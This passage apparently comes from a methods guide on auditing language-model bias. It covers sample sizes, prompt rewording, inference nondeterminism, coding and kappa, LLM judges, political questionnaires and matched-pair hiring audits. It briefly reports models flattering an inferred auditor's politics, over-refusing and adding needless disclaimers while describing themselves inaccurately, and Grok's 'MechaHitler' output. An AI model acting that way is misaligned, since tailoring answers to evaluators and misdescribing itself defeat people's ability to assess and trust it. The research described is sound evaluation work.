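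Repeating the test gives better evidence. The researchers reran 306 of the cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the order of the groups was the same in 92.8% and 94.1% of them, respectively. Chance differences would not have reappeared so consistently. However, a language model had written the personas, including their personalities and preferences, and all three models played the same ones. If a conservative's persona already included a dislike of computers, all three models would have followed it. The agreement shows that the differences are repeatable with these personas, but not how much of the stereotype came from the models' choices and how much from the personas.

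Next, 500 American adults compared the 306 cases in pairs and chose which case in each pair deserved review more, making 8,010 choices. On pairs that many people saw, two people's choices matched 52.9% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. Yet when the researchers pooled the choices, 36 cases had clearly higher priority and 34 had clearly lower priority. When they shuffled the choices at random, about 17 cases in total stood out in either direction.

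Some participants gave reasons that were themselves stereotypes. In one case, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it fitted how a woman would behave. In another case, male personas called a caregiver more often than female ones, and a participant rejected the numbers, saying that women are "more attentive to children's needs for sure". A crowd can notice what a specialist overlooks, but it may also accept a stereotype that most of its members share.

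### "Humanities red teaming"

IMDA and Alexander and colleagues collected hundreds of cases, but Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) complain in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* that critics in the humanities often rely on one. A scholar asks a model a question, gets a wrong or unexpected answer, and judges the whole system by that exchange. They call this "humanities red teaming" and describe the exchanges as n=1 experiments, meaning experiments with a single observation. They argue that criticism of a probabilistic system needs to deal in probabilities too.

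In his 1950 proposal for testing whether a computer can pass for a person, Alan Turing predicted that after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the computer correctly. Readers often remember the test as a single conversation, but checking this prediction would take many, just as measuring how often a model produces biased outputs takes many outputs.

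Offert and Dhaliwal's main example is the malformed hand. Early image generators often drew too many or too few fingers, even in response to "A photograph of a perfect human hand with five fingers". Many critics used the glitch to show what such systems could not do, and it even appeared in an academic project on the authenticity of war photographs. Later models fixed the glitch, and Offert and Dhaliwal say this all but invalidated the critiques built on it.

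The example doesn't fit the charge very well, because the critics had plenty of observations. Early image generators botched hands repeatedly, and anyone could check this in a few minutes. The critics' mistake was to treat a fault of particular versions as a limit of the technology. Their claim that image generators can't draw hands became false, but it would still be true if they had said only that the version they tested that month usually got hands wrong. A claim about bias can go out of date in the same way, however many outputs it rests on.

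Offert and Dhaliwal, humanities scholars themselves, call their critique "somewhat polemical", and they don't count how many studies depend on a single exchange. They also don't want the humanities to copy computer science, and they are scathing about experiments that try to prove machines can make art by having people pick the nicer of two pictures on a screen. They still see a place for close reading, provided the reader remembers that even the best anecdote is a sample.

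### How many outputs are enough

The mathematics of samples is short. Suppose a prompt produces a biased output with probability p, and each run is independent of the others. One output is free of the failure with probability 1 − p, and n outputs are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate p is 2%, a researcher who collects 50 outputs has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of seeing at least one failure. Even careful researchers would see none more than a third of the time.

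If all 50 outputs are clean, the same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives 5.8%, the rate at which 50 clean outputs would occur only 5% of the time. Higher rates are implausible at 95% confidence, but a rate of 4% or 5% remains quite possible. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of outputs gives nearly the same limit.

| Outputs | Chance of seeing a 2% failure at least once | Highest plausible rate if no output fails |
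|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 5.8% |
| 150 | 95% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 1.0% |

A single failure is some evidence about the failure rate if it came on the first and only attempt, because such a failure would be unlikely if the rate were below 5%. But critics rarely say how many attempts they made. If the failure was the only one in 40 attempts, the best estimate of the rate is 2.5%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 13%. The published example looks the same in both cases, so critics should report the number of attempts with it.

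Single outputs can also hide a bias. *Auditing*, a web essay by a colleague of Kirkwood Adams at Columbia University, describes how the two asked the image generator DALL-E 3 to "show a college student studying" and got a handsome young white man at a laptop. That picture alone doesn't reveal a gender bias, because a perfectly balanced generator would show a man about half the time. They repeated the prompt 49 times, and only two of the 50 pictures showed someone they might read as a woman.

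Two in 50 is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 14%. The sample is too small to tell a rate of 2% from one of 10%, but it is large enough to rule out an even split. If each picture had an even chance of showing a woman, only about one sample of 50 in 900 billion would have two or fewer women. The number of outputs a study needs therefore depends on the claim, since 50 can establish a strong default but are nearly useless for showing that a rare failure never happens.

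These figures all apply to one wording. To see whether the pattern went further, the essayist prompted for a middle-aged woman with short dark hair, working on an essay about Homer's *Odyssey* at a worn oak desk. The picture showed such a woman, but in much the same composition as before. This hints that the composition is typical of the generator and not just of the short prompt, though it is only one picture. Repeating a prompt shows how often a pattern appears for that wording, but a researcher also needs to vary the prompt before calling the pattern typical of the generator.

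### Changing the wording

Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, show how much a single wording of a prompt can mislead. They asked models for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia pages, taken from lists for France, Japan, Ethiopia and Portland, Oregon. For each person, they worded the request in 32 ways, using every combination of five small changes, such as "day" for "date" or a missing capital letter. They kept the temperature at or near zero so that differences in the answers would come from the wording and not from sampling.

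Self-consistency here is the probability that two answers picked at random from the 32 are the same. It equals the sum of the squared shares of each distinct answer. If 24 of the answers give one date and 8 give another, the score is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%.

The best model, GPT-4 as it stood in July 2023, had an average score of 70.5% and answered correctly 54.4% of the time. When all 32 of its answers about a person agreed, it was right 90.8% of the time. Consistency was thus a useful sign of accuracy, but far from a guarantee. Falcon-7B, a smaller model, was perfectly consistent about 20 people and right about only one. Across all the models, answers were more consistent for people whose Wikipedia pages had more readers.

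Jacomy and Borra designed a simpler version for classrooms, which anyone can try. Pilati, Munk and Venturini (2024) reprint it in *Repurposing Generative AI for Social Research*. ChatGPT gave several different birth dates for the musician Jon Micah Sumrall, including 25 October 1977, 28 December 1977, 26 December 1979 and 24 May 1980, all worded with equal confidence. Wikipedia lists 13 October 1980. Students have to open a new chat for each attempt, or the model will repeat its earlier answer.

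The technique of rewording prompts carries over to research on bias, but the accuracy figures don't, because a story about a nurse has no correct answer the way a birth date does. If a demeaning portrayal disappears when "date" becomes "day", the researcher has found something about that prompt. If it survives 32 rewordings, it is much more plausibly a tendency of the model. Still, the 32 outputs are not independent evidence, because they come from the same weights, and Falcon-7B's results show that a model can make the same mistake every time.

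### Running the same prompt again

Researchers who want repeatable results often set the temperature to zero, where the model still allows it. This should make the model always pick the most likely next token (greedy decoding), but the same prompt can still produce different texts. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero and got distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the words stayed the same. Rewording the prompts raised the figures to 57% and 27%.

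The cause is that computers round very large and very small numbers when they add, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suiche gives a simple example in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

A provider's servers process users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the servers are. Batch size affects the order in which the model adds numbers, which can slightly change how the results are rounded. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can decide between them, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies varying batch size as the main reason the same request can get different answers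 at temperature zero, an explanation Willison (2025) finds convincing. Thinking Machines sent one request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, which, according to Suiche, were identical for the first 102 tokens.

The effect of rounding differences grows with the length of the text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference near the start can change all the reasoning that follows. When the temperature is above zero, the hardware can also shift the token probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts and found them negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of a given pronoun for a nurse could easily fall in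 that range.

Fifty identical stories from a perfectly repeatable model can't show how often users with ordinary settings get a biased one. It is usually better to let the outputs vary and count the biased ones, since totals tend to be steadier than individual outputs. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran its whole task three times because GPT-5 offered no temperature setting. Individual answers could differ from run to run, but the success rate stayed close to 96%.

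Updates are harder to handle than rounding because they can change the rate itself. Providers alter commercial systems without notice, and the same prompt can produce different results months later. Offert and Dhaliwal add that companies constantly test variants of a product on different users, so two people may be using different systems on the same afternoon. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends reporting the exact model version, settings and date, and archiving the raw outputs. The archive matters most for an isolated finding, since it may be the only evidence left once the model has changed.

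When a researcher fails to reproduce a biased output, the provider may have fixed the problem, or the researcher may have been unlucky. If the biased output occurs in 10% of runs, someone who tries ten times has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of never seeing it.

### When one case is enough

A single output is enough to support some criticisms. If a company says that its model never ranks people by race, one authentic ranking disproves the claim, however many other outputs are clean. A single output can also do harm. If a chatbot falsely tells an employer that someone is a criminal, that person has a complaint regardless of how often the chatbot makes such errors. Likewise, people could object when Grok called itself "MechaHitler" without first measuring how often it did so.

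The answer works for biases that a reader can see in one output, such as a slur or a demeaning statement about a group, but not for biases that appear only across many outputs. For example, the fault that *Auditing* describes is that almost all of the pictures show men, and no single picture of a male student is biased. The prison dialogue falls between these cases. It repeats a stereotype that a Singaporean reader may well find offensive, but it can't show that the model gives that crime to that name more often than to other names.

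Proving that a model can produce a given output is also easier than it looks. The softmax function gives every token some probability above zero, so almost any text is possible in principle unless the system cuts off unlikely tokens. A finding is therefore more informative the less effort it took. A slur that appears after a plain request for a bedtime story is much more alarming than the same slur after 200 attempts and an instruction to imitate a bigot, although both prove that the model can write it. IMDA sensibly kept the effort low and visible by allowing at most three prompts, from someone acting as an ordinary user.

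A single case also cannot show that one model is worse than another, or that a repair has worked. A developer who tries to fix the model's response to the prison prompt and then gets one harmless dialogue has learned very little. Three hundred dialogues without the stereotyped match would put the match's rate below about 1% for that prompt and model version.

Red-teaming is most useful for finding rare failures. If an ordinary request goes badly wrong once in 10,000 runs, a sample of 50 will miss the failure 99.5% of the time, but a service that handles a million such requests a day will produce it about a hundred times. A red-teamer may find it in an afternoon by trying unusual wordings, but will still not know how often it happens in ordinary use.

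## From generated text to a finding: reading, coding and scoring

Every failure rate depends on which outputs researchers count as failures. They decide this by reading a few outputs closely, sorting all of them by hand under written rules, or having a program score them. Many studies combine these methods.

### Close reading

Close reading means reading slowly, with attention to word choice, point of view and omissions. For the invented stories about nurses and surgeons, the researcher counted how often a superior overruled the main character. A close reader might also notice details that the researcher could then count, such as the narrator calling the surgeon "Dr Hughes" and the nurse "Emma", or explaining the surgeon's hesitation but never the nurse's.

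*Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (Klein, Martin et al., 2026) describes how humanities scholars build general theories from specific objects, such as a poem or a court transcript. One of its examples is *Constab Ballads*, a 1912 book of verse by the Jamaican-American poet Claude McKay. To interpret it, a scholar has to learn McKay's version of Jamaican dialect and know a good deal of Caribbean history. Interpreting generated text can require the same kind of knowledge, as it did with the Thai idiom in Singapore's red-teaming challenge.

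A scholar can read only a small share of a large set this way, and will be tempted to pick the most striking stories. Choosing stories at random removes that temptation, but the scholar can still read only a few. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich, 2025) notes that scholars in these fields have often distrusted computational methods for sacrificing nuance to gain scale. It argues that language models can ease this trade-off because they use some context when sorting texts, but that they should support interpretation, not replace it.

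### Coding schemes and kappa

To code a whole set of outputs, researchers write a codebook with a definition of each category, examples and rules for borderline cases. For instance, they have to decide whether a doctor's advice counts as "superior overrules main character".

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) examines which side models take when users ask for help with writing about political issues. Its coding scheme has five labels, from "only pro" to "only con", plus one for refusals. An essay that praises capitalism throughout is "only pro", and one that also mentions a few risks is "mostly pro". Two of the researchers coded 500 responses and disagreed on 14. The scheme makes thousands of texts comparable by recording only their stance, so an essay that praises capitalism for reducing poverty gets the same label as one that praises it for rewarding the deserving.

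Percentage agreement can flatter a pair of coders, because two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 stories and mark whether a superior overrules the nurse.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 65 | 5 | 70 |
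| Coder A: no | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 85 stories: 65 that both mark "yes" and 20 that both mark "no". If each coder had assigned the same number of yeses at random, both would mark "yes" on 0.70 × 0.75, or 52.5%, of the stories and "no" on 0.30 × 0.25, or 7.5%. Chance alone would produce 60 agreements. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.63, so the coders got 63% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement.

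If one coder had instead said "yes" to 90 stories and the other to 91, chance would produce about 83 agreements, and the same 85 agreements would give a kappa of only 0.13. Bias researchers often meet this problem because many of the portrayals they look for are either very rare or nearly universal.

A high kappa shows that two coders apply a rule in the same way, but the rule may not measure what the study is about. If a codebook counts every nurse who follows a doctor's instruction as submissive, two coders could agree on all 100 stories, and the results would still count ordinary hospital work as a stereotype. Coders who overlook the same things will also agree.

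A low kappa can come from how a category is defined as well as from careless coding. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) had two people label real chat prompts by what the user wanted, and compared their labels with the study's own. Kappa averaged 0.97 for requests for help with writing, but 0.40 for requests for information and 0.27 for requests for the model's opinion. The study counted "Is mass immigration generally beneficial to the host country?" as a request for an opinion because it calls for a value judgement, but the coders tended to read such questions as requests for facts. Chalkidis calls the definition a design choice, and a tighter codebook could raise the kappa without making that choice more correct.

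### Automated scoring

Large audits produce too many texts to code by hand. IssueBench collected five responses to each of 636,000 prompts from each of eight models, or about 25 million texts. A coder who spent a minute on each text would need more than 200 working years.

They therefore had a language model apply the codebook, and chose the model by testing 13 candidates on the 500 hand-coded responses. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.77 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight. Its score rose to 0.88 when the researchers merged the "only" and "mostly" categories, and it almost never mistook "pro" for "con". Its labels are therefore a good guide to which side an essay takes, but a less reliable guide to how firmly the essay takes it.

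Researchers call a language model used this way a judge. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) explains why it isn't enough for a judge's scores to correlate with human scores. A judge that gave every text 20 points too many would still correlate perfectly with them. The study therefore also calculates kappa and compares it with the kappa between human raters, which was 0.80 on its task.

Agreement between two judges also doesn't show that their scores are accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. Both models tended to score too high, so part of their agreement was shared error. A good average can also hide poor agreement with humans on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested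 three judges on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The average kappa with the human consensus was 0.66, but on individual criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion, it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the criterion and the judge.

Small labelling errors can change a study's conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Labels from the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and labels from the smaller models for about half. In most of these errors, the labels missed a real difference. The risk of a wrong conclusion was as low as 5% for detecting humour, but with some models it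 rose above 65% for ideology and framing, which are close to what bias researchers code.

Baumann and colleagues found that a dishonest researcher could produce a "significant" difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, just by choosing among these models and a handful of prompt wordings. They also found no link between how well human coders agreed on a task and how often automated labels led to wrong conclusions about it, so a high kappa between coders doesn't mean a task is safe to automate.

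Human labels gave better protection against false findings. With 100 human labels and no automated ones, false positives occurred about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and automated labels without a statistical correction. But a study with only 100 labels will miss many real differences, and even with 1,000 the overall error rate was about 20%. A careful study would hand-code a random sample, report kappa for every category, and check whether the result holds with a different judge and with a reworded judge prompt.

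### What a political questionnaire measures

Coders and judges can apply a label perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what researchers say it measures. Political questionnaires are a good test case because many studies have given them to models.

The most popular is the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

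In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found twelve papers that had given this test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice. They removed that instruction and tried ten models. The most compliant model picked an option for 76% of the propositions, and three versions of GPT never picked one. They then put increasing pressure on the models, up to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still hardly ever chose an option, but GPT-3.5 chose one at least 80% of the time.

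Two coders read 100 of the answers in which a model had not picked an option. Of these, 95 emphasized that the model could not express opinions, and 63 contained arguments for both sides. The forced-choice format had therefore excluded the kind of answer these models usually gave.

Next, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model for free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 23, and neither model changed in the other direction on any. This suggests acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire contains, which survey researchers also find in people. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) pairs its agree-or-disagree items with open questions partly for this reason. Length may also matter, since a post, unlike a single label,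 has room for reservations that could tip the overall stance.

The prompt's wording also had a large effect. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition, the model's position on the political compass shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

These models are long out of date, and the test still has defenders. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed choices lose much of what an open answer would contain, but defends the test as a consistent way to compare many models. It also cites evidence that different questionnaires place models on the same side of the spectrum. Most of these questionnaires share a format and could share its distortions, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which ran the test in 14 languages,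 adds that the test's designers had Western politics in mind, so its two axes may fit some countries poorly.

### What newer studies found

IssueBench provides a more independent check because its prompts request writing rather than opinions. They combine 212 issues with 3,916 templates taken from real conversations, misspellings included. Even when the issues were worded neutrally, each model took a single stance in at least half of its responses on more than 70% of them, though that stance was often balanced. IssueBench also compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, and all eight were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Forced choices therefore don't fully explain the left lean found with questionnaires.

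Open-ended prompts can distort results too. Chalkidis compared templates like IssueBench's with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 had written from real examples, and scored GPT-5.4 mini's responses from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral. On climate change, responses to neutral requests for information scored −1.63 with the templates and −0.39 with Claude's prompts, where negative scores lean towards urgent action. The templates included the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which suggests that a response is needed. Across all topics, responses to neutral templates were on average 0.48 from 0, compared with 0.07 for Claude's prompts.

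Chalkidis concludes that templates overstate a model's lean. In support of this, human raters found the Claude-written prompts about as realistic as real ones, and the templates less realistic. But the study had too few real prompts to measure the lean on those, so its evidence that the two methods give different results is stronger than its evidence for which is right.

In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Barmettler compared how language models answer abstract questions with how they make concrete decisions. Sixty-six models answered Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and they generally agreed most with left-wing politicians and least with right-wing ones. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. One refused almost every time. Five of the other eight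 agreed most often with Die Mitte, a centrist party. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. This pattern looks more like caution about change than ideology.

Both of Barmettler's instruments forced a choice, so forced choice alone can't explain the difference. Memory might explain it, because the referendums took place between 2021 and 2026 and some models may have learned the results in training. GPT-5.4 sided with the winners in 47 of the 48 referendums. A model that recalled results would seem to agree with whichever parties win most often. Repeating the experiment with votes held after the models' training would help to separate recall from judgement.

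Questionnaires also give a model clues about who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 questions on which American voters are sharply divided. Under the usual prompt, which gives no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. This fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When asked to describe an asker who had given no identity, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their answers, often because of the multiple-choice format. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the left lean is real under the usual prompt. But a score from that prompt describes how a model answers someone who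 seems to be a researcher, and many users don't come across that way.

Personality questionnaires have a similar problem. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits that language models have, such as refusing too often or adding needless disclaimers. The models' answers were very consistent. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the same models' responses to ordinary prompts. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09. Wordiness was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

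Three language models also rated the responses. On one trait, responsiveness, their ratings correlated at 0.53 with the self-descriptions of the 25 models studied, while the human ratings correlated at only 0.18. Contreras treats this as suggestive because the sample is so small. A researcher who had checked the questionnaire only against automated judges would have thought that it worked for responsiveness.

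Self-descriptions may be more useful under narrower conditions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues that they match behaviour only in some cases. It tests whether the match depends on asking about a specific action instead of a broad trait, and on asking in the same session as the task. If so, asking a model about a particular refusal might predict behaviour that asking about its general caution would not.

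### Whose reading counts

Many humanities scholars have a deeper objection, which better questionnaires would not resolve. The first of the eight claims in *Provocations from the Humanities* is "Models make words, but people make meaning". Klein and colleagues draw on the critic Roland Barthes, who held that the reader's interpretation, not the author's intention, determines what a text means. This idea suits generated text well, because it has no human author whose intention could settle a dispute. They also claim that AI can never be "representative", since every dataset encodes somebody's perspective. They advise researchers to document that perspective instead of looking for a dataset without one, advice that applies to codebooks too.

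Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, turn this position into proposals for testing models. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation. They argue that meaning arises only in a context, that several valid readings can coexist, and that conflicts between readings need not end with one winner. Standard benchmarks, which score models on fixed tasks with one right answer, suit cultural work badly on this view. Kommers and colleagues offer three principles instead:

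- Evaluation should be iterative, with several exchanges instead of a single prompt. In one study they cite, some humanlike behaviour, such as building a relationship with the user, appeared only after several turns.
- It should include people, because harms such as manipulation and over-reliance arise when somebody uses the system.
- It should measure cultural context as well as output, and ask how and why a response is appropriate in a particular setting. They cite a dataset that groups people's ratings by demographic background.

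Someone choosing between two models, or checking whether an update has reduced bias, needs measures that mean the same thing each time. If every evaluation depended entirely on its setting and readers, no one could say one model was worse than another. The third principle also raises the question of who speaks for a culture. Results become hard to compare when the judges differ, as they did between languages in Singapore's challenge.

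Some measures depend much less on interpretation. If a model scores an application four points lower after a researcher changes the applicant's name, readers will agree on the size of the gap, although they may disagree about whether it matters. Kommers and colleagues object to presenting a single score as valid everywhere, but they don't reject numbers, since several of the studies they recommend are benchmarks. Röttger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from experiments in their 2024 study, and recommend "local" claims about a model's behaviour in a specific use over "global" claims about its values.

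The humanities position is strongest where a coding scheme hides a judgement. Chalkidis's scale for climate change runs from urgent action to a more moderate position, so an essay that reports mainstream climate science may land on the urgent side. Whether that counts as bias depends on where a reader thinks the middle is, and the scale produces comparable numbers only because someone has already decided where the middle is. Chalkidis writes of a model's "stance" instead of its "bias" to avoid this implication, but newspaper readers will probably take it to mean bias anyway.

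Researchers can keep measures comparable without pretending that all readers agree. They can fix the prompts and the codebook, recruit readers from several groups, and report each group's results separately. Suppose readers in Lagos and Leeds judge stories about Nigerian hospitals from two models:

| Share of stories judged demeaning | Lagos readers | Leeds readers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% | 40% |
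| Model B | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Model A has the better average in these invented results, but readers in Lagos would prefer model B. Researchers who publish only the average are giving both groups' readings equal weight, perhaps without noticing. An automated judge trained to match the average would apply the same weighting to every text it scored. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds that when a text can have more than one correct rating, the way researchers collect and combine human ratings affects which judge they select and what they conclude about the model under test.

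## Matched-pair audits of bias

A matched pair is two prompts that are identical except for one feature, such as a job applicant's name. The design comes from field experiments that tested employers for discrimination, since employers seldom admit to it when asked.

### The résumé experiment

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. Social scientists call this a correspondence audit because the employer deals only with documents. Using résumés avoids two problems with earlier studies, which sent pairs of actors to interviews. The actors in a pair inevitably differed in more than race, and they knew what the study was about.

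Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records to choose names that were far more common among either Black or White babies, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but that many people did not identify as Black.

Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé got a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding name, at random. No employer saw the same résumé twice, since that would have given the experiment away. But random assignment made the résumés under Black-sounding and White-sounding names equally good on average, so the names could explain a difference in callbacks too large to be due to chance.

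Résumés with White names received a callback 9.65% of the time, and those with Black names 6.45%. Applicants would need to send about 10 résumés with a White name to get one callback, or about 15 with a Black name. This 3.2 percentage point gap in callback rates was as large as the effect of eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

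When the results are counted by advertisement, 8.4% of employers favoured the White applicants and 3.5% favoured the Black applicants. The other 88% treated them equally, usually by calling nobody. We can learn little about an employer from this kind of equal treatment, and audits of models have the same problem.

Bertrand and Mullainathan listed several weaknesses in their experiment. It measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages. Some employers may not have noticed the names, and Black Americans with distinctive names may not represent all Black Americans. The experiment also missed jobs that people find through friends and relatives.

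### What the gap measures

A correspondence audit estimates the average difference in the decision when only the group cue changes. Write Y_i(A) for the decision on application i when it carries a name from group A, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and Y_i(B) for the decision when the same application carries a name from group B. Over n applications, the gap is

Δ = (1/n) Σ_i [Y_i(A) − Y_i(B)]

Bertrand and Mullainathan could see an employer's decision on only one version of each application, so they had to compare averages across different résumés. A researcher can send a model both versions, each in a new conversation so that the first decision can't affect the second. The researcher can also test thousands of pairs without near-identical applicants raising suspicion, and repeating the audit costs little. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup,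 point out in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that writing matched résumés by hand is too slow for companies that keep retraining their matching software. The researchers have language models write the résumés instead, but a model asked to change an applicant's sex may also make the applicant sound more or less qualified.

A name can suggest social class as well as race, so a gap between names may not reflect race alone. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this by comparing callbacks with the education of mothers who gave their children each name, and found little relationship. The problem is worse when several features change at once. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each, prompting each model to act as an ordinary recruiter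 or as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was between 1% and 2.8% higher for the male versions.

However, the versions differed in more than name, title and pronouns. A man might be described as a "technical lead" and the woman as a "people manager", and an employer might pay a technical lead more regardless of gender. Keita and colleagues therefore tested four models on 300 of the résumés, varying the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap. Some models still responded to gender alone, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than the headline result suggests.

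### Is the gap larger than chance?

In this invented example, an auditor sends a model each of 1,000 applications twice, once with a name from group A and once with a name from group B, and asks whether to invite the applicant to an interview.

| | Name B: invited | Name B: rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name A: invited | 400 | 40 | 440 |
| Name A: rejected | 20 | 540 | 560 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

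The model invites 44% of applicants under the first name and 42% under the second, a gap of 2 percentage points. The decision is the same for both names in 940 pairs, so all the evidence of a gap comes from the other 60. If the model favoured neither group, each of those 60 pairs would be equally likely to favour either name, so about 30 would favour each.

McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that. With b pairs that favour only the first name and c that favour only the second, the statistic is

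(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 ≈ 6.7

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and a value of 6.7 or more about 1% of the time, so the gap is probably real. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

Pairing the applications made it possible to distinguish a 2-point gap from chance. If the auditor had sent the model 1,000 applications with one name and a different 1,000 with the other, differences in the applicants' qualifications would have added so much variation that a gap of that size could easily have been luck.

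The size of the gap doesn't show how often the name matters. If 400 pairs had favoured only the first name and 380 only the second, the gap would still be 2 points, but the statistic would be about 0.5. The decision would have changed in 780 of the 1,000 pairs, but the result would not show a significant preference for either group. Some of those changes might be unrelated to the names, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. To find out how many, the auditor has to send each prompt twice.

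### A hiring audit of fourteen models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used this test on a large scale. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, which gave 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in having a distinctively Black or White name. Each of fourteen models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a first telephone interview. Four of the models show the range of results:

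| Model (year of release) | Candidates advanced | Pairs where only the White name advanced | Pairs where only the Black name advanced | Gap in points (positive favours White names) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (2025) | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |

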